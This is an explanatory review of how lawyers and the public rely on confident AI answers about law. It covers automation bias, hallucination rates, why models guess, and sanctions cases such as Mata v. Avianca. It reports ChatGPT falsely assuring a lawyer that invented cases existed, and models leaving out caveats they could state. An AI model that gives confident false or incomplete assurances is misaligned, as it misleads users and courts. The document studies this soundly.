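# How lawyers and the public rely on confident but unverified AI answers about law

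## What does it mean to trust an AI answer the right amount?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer legal questions fluently and confidently, and their answers read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Lawyers use these systems for research and drafting. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey that put organisation-wide use of generative AI in the legal sector at roughly 40% in 2026. Self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer, use them too, often because they have no other help.

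It sometimes ends badly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited cases an AI system had made up. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams also discusses, is less famous and more puzzling. The law firm in that case had a written policy requiring independent verification of its AI tool's output, and one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations anyway. (A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact although it is invented or has no support in its source.)

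A lawyer who files an unverified AI answer may have trusted the tool too much, but the filing alone cannot establish that. A lawyer who believed every word would have filed the same document as one who had doubts but faced a midnight deadline and had no time to open a case database.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on how people use autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, and offered definitions that writers on AI still use. Trust is the attitude that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is the act of using what the machine produces. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a tool (a colleague praised it, it got the last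 three questions right) shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability affect the later steps, whatever the level of trust.

People can rely on a tool without trusting it much. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may think poorly of a system and still have to use it. A tenant with a court date and nobody else to ask is in roughly that position.

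*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intention to rely with how often they actually followed an AI system's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. More trusting people did follow more advice, but the scale would have been a poor predictor of who followed it. Lee and See report an older study, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), which scored people on complacency towards automation and then had them monitor an automated system. Surprisingly, in one condition the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7%. A survey of people's trust in AI on legal questions therefore measures something real, but it is weak evidence of what they will do with an answer.

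In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "over-reliance" only for behaviour, meaning that a person accepts wrong output or delegates what they should not. They count the *Mata* brief, which cited six non-existent cases, as an example, and observe that skilled professionals can also over-rely on AI when they lack time to evaluate its output.

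Whether a given level of trust is too high depends on the tool. Lee and See use the word calibration for how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Two of their other terms, resolution and specificity, matter at least as much in law. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a tool that is right 95% of the time about as much as one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the tool as a whole. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now uses it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The lawyer may not notice that the task has changed, and good summaries are weak evidence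 that the drafts will be good.

Appropriate reliance is the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust. Lee and See describe two ways it fails, which are using automation for tasks it cannot do well and rejecting it for tasks it can. Later researchers apply the idea to individual answers, so that a person relies appropriately by accepting an answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This standard is harder to meet than calibration on average, because a lawyer may correctly believe that a tool is right nine times in ten without knowing which answers are wrong.

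### Automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley named those two failures misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as one example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and gave up much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace a good deal of disuse to false alarms. If designers set an alarm without regard to how rare the danger is, most of its warnings will be false, and people stop heeding it. They also identify abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the performance of the people left to supervise it.

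Complacency and automation bias explain much of the misuse of automation. A complacent operator stops watching the machine closely, while an operator with automation bias tends to accept the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together the separate literatures on the two and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Busy people put their attention where it seems to be needed, so they watch a machine less closely when it has been right all morning.

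Medical researchers took up the idea after aviation researchers described it. Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review in 2012, mostly on software that advises clinicians. According to Okumura's summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they documented how often the bias occurs and what worsens or reduces it, and warned that relying too much on automated advice may lead people to adopt incorrect judgments.

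*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

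The study compared readings made with good advic​e to readings made with bad advice and included no unaided readings, so the gap may partly reflect help from the correct suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. The researchers also simulated the system and chose its error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that chatbots' fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

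### Errors of commission and omission

Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses something because the machine gave no prompt. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted the two separately among 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs with correct computer support, incorrect support or none.

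Williams applies the same words to the document the tool produces, which is the more useful sense for legal work. An error of commission is something wrong in the document, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source, or a misstated holding (what a court actually decided). An error of omission is something missing from it, such as a material fact or a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow). Williams reports one New York judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, which includes ignoring controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court.

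Checking an AI answer's citations can expose invented cases but won't reveal relevant cases it omitted. Suppose an AI tool writes a memorandum that cites five cases, all real, accurately quoted and favourable to the client, but omits a sixth that binds the court and went the other way. A lawyer who looks up every citation will find nothing wrong, because each check starts from a case the memorandum cites. If one of the five had been invented, the same check would have exposed it within minutes. To find the sixth case, the lawyer has to do the research again, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

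Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty, even in principle. That is perhaps a little strong, because a specialist who knows the leading case will notice when it is missing. But the specialist relies on prior knowledge to catch the omission, and a self-represented litigant lacks that knowledge. Some errors of commission are also hard to catch. According to Williams, a reviewer can spot a fabricated citation but will struggle with a misinterpretation, where the tool cites a real case but gets its meaning wrong.

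### The two rates

Two rates measure appropriate reliance for a given tool and task:

- acceptance rate = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
- catch rate = wrong answers caught ÷ all wrong answers

Under-reliance is the share of correct answers that a user rejects, and over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts. Suppose a tool answers 100 legal questions, 90 of them correctly. A user who accepts every answer has 0% under-reliance and 100% over-reliance. Another user checks the answers, accepts 81 of the 90 correct ones and catches 7 of the 10 wrong ones, which gives 10% under-reliance and 30% over-reliance.

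| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 90 (100%) | 81 (90%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 10 | 0 (0%) | 7 (70%) |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong answers acted on | 10 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 90 | 88 |

In the last row, the user who never checks scores higher. A single score for "correct decisions" favors blind acceptance whenever the tool is right often enough, and the advantage grows as tools improve. With a worse tool the ranking flips, even if both people accept right answers and catch wrong ones at the same rates as before. If only 60 of the 100 answers were right, blind acceptance would yield 60 correct decisions and checking would yield 82 (54 right answers accepted and 28 wrong ones caught).

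Which of them does better in practice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Checking saves this user from 7 wrong answers but leads them to reject 9 right ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is therefore worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A lawyer who can look the point up elsewhere loses perhaps half an hour by rejecting a right answer, which is far less harmful than citing an invented case in a court filing.

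Rejecting a correct answer can do more harm to someone with nowhere else to look. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans receive insufficient help for 92% of their civil legal problems. If one of them rejects a correct answer about a filing deadline or a defence to eviction, they may get no other answer, and a valid claim may lapse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who have seen a machine err sometimes ignore its accurate recommendations, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. People who followed advice to distrust everything a chatbot produces would reject all of its correct answers along with the wrong ones.

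A combined score can also mislead in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from participants accepting more of the correct advice. They got no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

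The two rates don't show whether a person who agreed with a correct answer relied on the AI or already thought the same. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide. Researchers count only the cases where the advice conflicts with the first answer. They measure the share of people who switched after starting wrong and receiving correct advice, and the share who kept their answer after starting right and receiving wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review collected a first answer. The method suits lawyers who already have a view of the law better than members of the public, who often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Twenty of the 22 studies also tested novices, mostly lay people and crowd workers, and about half included a caveat that the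 tasks or participants were a poor match for real decisions.

### Calibration of the model and calibration of the user

Computer scientists use "calibration" to describe a system. A model is well calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain are correct. Lee and See use the word to describe a person's trust. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A lawyer who has tested a tool on her own kind of question, and knows it is wrong a fifth of the time, has well-calibrated trust in it even if it sounds certain in every answer. A model may also produce accurate confidence scores that its users never look at.

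Good model calibration could help users decide which answers to check, because answers would show more doubt where errors were more likely. Okumura's summary of earlier work reports mixed evidence on this. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models' assessments of their own answers correlated to some extent with accuracy, but were overconfident on particularly difficult tasks.

AI models can also leave out caveats that they are able to give. Okumura gave four leading models of mid-2026 the same statistical findings about AI adoption in organisations, asking for academic scrutiny in some prompts and practical advice in others. In each case the evidence was too weak to show cause and effect. The models pointed this out in 91.7% to 100% of responses to the academic prompts, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of responses to the practical ones. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships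 brought the caution back in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so the models had been able to express it from the start. A reader who took the absence of caveats in the practical answers as a sign of solid evidence would have been misled by more than four in five of them. None of the scenarios involved law, but a person with a legal problem is also asking for practical advice.

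## How often are AI answers about law wrong, and does their tone show it?

Published error rates for AI answers about law range from about 1% to nearly 90%. Part of this spread is due to improvements in the models, since the highest figures come from 2023 models. Much of the rest is due to differences in how researchers define an error. Some count only citations to nonexistent court decisions, while others mark an answer wrong if it omits any point a lawyer would need.

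### Five kinds of false citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the false citations that US courts had discussed into five kinds. They run roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest:

1. A non-existent case. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision.
2. A mismatched name. A lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York.
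3. A wrong page. The case is the right one, but the cited page does not contain the quotation or support the point.
4. A misquotation. A plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, where that sentence does not appear.
5. A misstated holding. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss.

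A database lookup exposes the first two kinds, as the same researchers explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, but the other three require the text of the opinion. Whether the third or fourth is harder to check depends on the reader's access. Anyone with the opinion open can search it for the quoted words, but free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so a person without a paid subscription may be unable to check a page reference. However, a wrong page usually does the least harm of the five. A misstated holding is the hardest to notice because the reader has to understand the decision and compare it with the claim.

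Even looking a case up in a legal database has failed as a check at least once. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his opinion as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the invented case's full text, with links to the other invented cases it cited. They removed it within days.

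A citation can also pass all five checks and still mislead. In one Thai case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses the case to show how a model that relies on today's text will cite the correct section, describe it accurately and reach the wrong result. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the general point that a real citation makes a claim reliable only if the cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

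### The early measurements

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues put more than 800,000 questions with checkable answers to general-purpose models from 2023. The questions ranged from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions were in tension, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the models did worse on the complex ones. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2, but Stanford HAI elsewhere gives the range as 58% to 82%.

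Legal publishers responded with research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested this claim and found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LLRX reports rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4, the comparison model.

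GPT-4's error rate was 58% in one study and 43% in the other. The studies used different questions, and an error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Both studies show that retrieval reduced errors without eliminating them, but they are too old to establish how often a tool from late 2026 is wrong.

### False citations in eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models had solved the problem. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users. The prompts were modelled on real filings in which courts had found AI hallucinations. The team then checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and the free database CourtListener.

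The early GPT-3.5 models produced false citations about 25% of the time. The rate fell to 1.23% for an August 2024 GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are lower bounds because Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, not real cases cited for something they never decided.

Even an error rate of a few percent is a problem when a legal document contains many citations. The table covers a filing with 20 citations and assumes, for simplicity, that each is equally likely to be false, independently of the others.

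| Model | False citations | Expected number in 20 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, early versions | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would leave more filings free of them than the last column suggests. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases. GPT-3.5 relied mostly on landmark cases, and the median case it cited had itself been cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, that median fell as low as 105. Obscure precedents may fit an argument better, but lawyers have to look them up, even if they could catch an error about a landmark case from memory.

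Every rate of this kind depends on the reference database, because a real case that is missing from it looks invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) scored identical AI-written legal text against two versions of the same national registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15–21% with one version and 0.1–1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four systems changed too. Liu and colleagues used Westlaw alongside a free database, so an error of that size is less likely in their test, but small differences between studies still deserve little weight.

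### Models in use in late 2026

Newer tests cover much stronger models but measure other things. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests them on 120 legal tasks with the source documents attached, such as reviewing a company's contracts before an acquisition. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* defines a material hallucination as one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced 0.03 of these per task at most of its settings, or about one in every 33 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced 0.75 per task at its highest setting, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 produced 1.68.

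Muse Spark's work contained the most misleading errors of the 15 top-ranked entries, but it also met the highest share of the graders' criteria for good work, 96.0%. A supervising partner who judged the documents' reliability by how complete they looked would have got the ranking badly wrong.

Legal research is harder, because the model has to find the law as well as apply it. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models with case-law and web search answer questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passes only if it contains every required element, about nine on average. As of November 5, 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.77% of the questions. Most of the other 44% are probably closer to omissions than hallucinations, since one missing element is enough to fail. Vals AI defends this strict standard by arguing that a partly correct answer may seem sound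 while leaving out a critical point. The average pass rate across all 91 models was lowest in family law, at 15.9%, a field where many people have no lawyer.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on Thai law, using questions taken from real decisions and grading answers on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (which anyone can download) recalled any Thai law. A search tool improved the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. When 13 models read the current text of an amended section instead of the text that applied to the case, their scores fell by an average of 0.25 points. All of that loss came from amendments that changed the rule and not just the wording. A check that compares only section numbers would not detect that a model had used the wrong version of a section.

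None of these tests counts invented US case citations, so they can't show whether the 6.57% rate from late 2025 has fallen. They suggest that some of the best models now have a bigger problem with leaving things out than with making things up, and that models released within weeks of each other still differ greatly.

### Where AI does better than lawyers

Lawyers make mistakes too, and on some tasks AI models already make fewer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Stone, Salinas and colleagues had 16 American law professors write and answer 40 questions that contract-law students might ask. The professors then compared answers in pairs without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's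 learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

The 75% figure measures preference, and fluent writing could explain some of it, although the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. The harm flags are closer to an error rate, and human answers were flagged more than three times as often as AI answers. But the answers were short explanations of a core first-year subject, written for students, and the professors weren't checking research memoranda or looking up citations.

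In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman has been injured in a car accident, and the court must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages, or Nebraska, which does not. Versions of the case varied the court's location, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 applied the legally correct state's law every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

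The test measured whether the model could apply law it had been given. The judges had received the facts, both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority cited, so nobody had to find or recall a case, and there were only two possible outcomes. Posner and Saran also warn that some of the judges' "errors" may not be errors. Half of the versions used a flexible standard (the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case), and a judge who departed from the expected answer may have been using the discretion it allows. GPT-5 still made no mistakes under either the rigid rule or the flexible standard, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI models can't reason about law. A lawyer who supplies the authorities and asks which rule applies has better reason to trust the answer than a litigant who asks AI to find supporting cases.

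### What tone reveals

Users could tolerate a fairly high error rate if models sounded less certain when they were wrong, because they would know which answers to check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested whether this happens in three systems that Indian students and the public use: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, and the search tool Perplexity. In early 2026, the researchers gave each system 60 contract disputes, adapted from real cases with the names removed, and asked for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

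John and colleagues counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of 9 or 10. Meta AI gave them in 19 of the 60 disputes (31.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and ChatGPT in 4 (6.7%). The systems did worst on ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments. The amendment made it much easier to get a court order that a party carry out a contract. ChatGPT got 70% of those ten cases right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The researchers suspect that the many judgments from before the amendment outweighed the newer law in training, but they could not inspect the systems to check.

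The prompt probably inflated the confidence scores, because it told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and demanded a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn against reading the results as a fixed trait of the models. The gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity is also only five cases out of 60. The measure doesn't show whether right answers receive a score of 9 much more often than wrong ones, which would make that score a useful signal. Meta AI's mean score of 9.1 suggests that its scores had little room to differ between right and wrong answers.

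Most people never ask an AI for a numerical estimate of its confidence, so they have to judge it from the wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely that" in 13 models' answers on general tasks, not specifically legal ones. They generated several answers to each question and used the consistency of those answers as a measure of the model's internal confidence. They then calculated the average confidence associated with each phrase.

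The phrases differed little in the confidence behind them, and the confidence behind each one changed from task to task. For GPT-5, the confidence behind a phrase in one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it in further questions of the same kind with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 on a different kind of task. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and dropped clearly for most other models.

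A hedge is probably some evidence that an AI answer is less reliable, but whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "likely" adds little. Even a hedge that exactly matched the model's internal confidence would be an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The absence of a hedge is even weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the models in Okumura's experiment rarely included caveats unprompted when asked for practical advice.

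### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, traces confident errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. The paper shows that this would produce some errors even if every sentence in the text were true. One of its examples is a person's birthday. A legal citation is similar because the volume and page where a publisher printed a case can't be predicted from the case's name. A model that has not retained the citation can still produce something in exactly the right form.

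In the later stage, developers train and compare models on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Guessing is then the better policy however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, guessing earns

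*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, when it is more than 90% sure. An invented case in a court filing costs far more than an extra search, so legal work calls for a high penalty, and an ordinary accuracy test applies none.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of several holdings the court had attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and every question offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none was right. In one example, all six picked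 the same wrong holding.

These were mostly cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and the strongest models may well do better. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of those questions. But its caution also led it to answer "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present, while none of the generative models did so in more than 8%.

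Developers can evidently reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions in six fields, including law, and subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a refusal. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. That implies it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, or more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. When Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time, and nearly always declined to answer or gave a partial answer instead. These figures pool all six fields, but they show that a model that knows more does not necessarily guess less.

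### Are rare errors harder to expect?

The rarer a tool's errors are, the less likely users are to discover them through experience. Someone who checks 100 citations from a tool with a 25% error rate is practically certain to find false ones. At a 1.23% error rate, they have a 29% chance of finding none. They would then reasonably conclude that the tool is reliable, and nearly 99% of its citations would be real. But a court can sanction a lawyer for one invented case among hundreds of real ones.

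Parasuraman and Manzey's psychological account of complacency also predicts that people will check less as tools improve. John and colleagues' survey of Indian law students is consistent with this: those who had come across fabricated citations reported more checking than those who had not. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied a legal tool's error rate and observed how users responded, so the effect in law is an inference, though I think most automation researchers would expect it.

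The checks people have learned to make may also miss the errors that remain. Lawyers learned from *Mata* to look for cases that don't exist. If the tool has instead misstated a holding or relied on a repealed section, finding a real source behind every citation will make the lawyer more confident in a wrong answer.

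## What do court records show about people who filed unchecked AI answers?

Courts around the world have written more than 2,300 decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. Most include little about what the filer believed, but *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, provides much more detail because both lawyers had to testify.

### How the *Mata* brief reached the court

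Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only practised in state courts. Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work.

In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz needed to know whether a bankruptcy could pause the filing deadline, a question he knew nothing about. He turned to ChatGPT after the legal database Fastcase didn't help, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Inner City Press (2023) reported live from the later hearing that he told the judge he thought ChatGPT was a search engine.

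LoDuca filed the brief on March 1 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of the missing ones. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. Judge Castel could not find several of the cases either, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies.

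Schwartz looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only before answering the judge's order. He explained the result away, telling the court, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He had assumed that ChatGPT was finding the case somewhere, and it never occurred to him that the case could be made up.

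He also asked ChatGPT, which told him that *Varghese* was a real case. A copy of Wikipedia's article on *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* quotes ChatGPT as saying that the cases "indeed exist" and reports that it said they were on LexisNexis and Westlaw. On April 25 the lawyers gave the court what they presented as excerpts from the cases. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim over one man's death, turned into a different man's claim about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

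The lawyers began to admit the truth only on May 25. In June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm and ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He found bad faith, based on conscious avoidance and false statements, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

Schwartz's question to ChatGPT verified nothing, because the answer came from the tool he was meant to be checking. He also searched a database for *Varghese*, and it correctly returned no such case, but he trusted ChatGPT so much that he assumed the database had a gap. Telling him to check his citations might not have helped, since he had checked this one and misread the result.

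LoDuca never used ChatGPT. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and would have made the same mistake if Schwartz had invented the cases himself.

Some of this testimony may be unreliable. LoDuca admitted that he had lied about being on vacation to get more time, and Castel did not believe Schwartz's claim that he thought "F.3d", the abbreviation for a series of federal court reports, meant "federal district, third department".

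### An English case and a large firm

In England's best-known case, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council*, it is uncertain whether AI was used at all. The claimant's side, challenging a council's decision, cited five authorities that did not exist. *The insider* (Regan, 2025) notes that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from, although AI was suspected. *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (Mosby) reports that the barrister could not explain them to the court's satisfaction. In May 2025 two High Court judges held a hearing on whether to begin contempt proceedings, and their judgment of June 6 gave guidance on lawyers' duties when they use AI for research. The case is strong evidence that a lawyer cited authorities without reading them, but much weaker evidence that anyone trusted a chatbot.

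Schwartz had a weak database and an unfamiliar question, but lawyers with greater resources have made the same mistake. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a firm with more than 1,000 attorneys, drafted motions with the firm's own AI platform. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which the legal software company compiled from the court orders, reports that two other lawyers signed the motions without reviewing them. In February 2025 the court fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

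### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and found little data on hallucinations. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out allegations, apart from a few judgment calls, and does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

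A filing therefore becomes an entry only if somebody notices the error, the judge mentions it in a written decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. If a lawyer withdraws a brief before the judge writes anything about it, Charlotin has nothing to count. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and says his coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

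Entries in the database often rest on an inference that someone used AI. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a version from about the end of May 2026, only six name a tool. Charlotin marks the tool as "implied" in 39 and unidentified in five.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reported 149 cases that June. By late December the total was about 712, with some 90% of the decisions written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,522 around the end of May 2026, and 2,334 by November 23, when Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiled Charlotin. He told her that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

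### Who appears in the record

Most of the people in these decisions have no lawyer. That was true from the start. Eight days before *Mata*, according to eDiscovery Today, a court ruled in a case where a self-represented plaintiff had cited several fake cases. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford counted 160 US entries for self-represented litigants and 114 for lawyers in October 2025. A year later, Vaquill AI counted about 885 and 587. The total grew more than fivefold, while the self-represented share rose only from 58% to 60%.

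The share of self-represented litigants is higher in Canada. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 in which courts flagged non-existent cases, and 87 of them (78.4%) involved self-represented litigants. Courts identified 211 invented cases, but 54 of the decisions did not list the false citations, so the real number is probably higher. In 82 decisions, courts found or presumed that AI was responsible. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker and so has an interest in the problem, argues that a person without legal training has no reason to doubt a confident, well-formatted list of cases.

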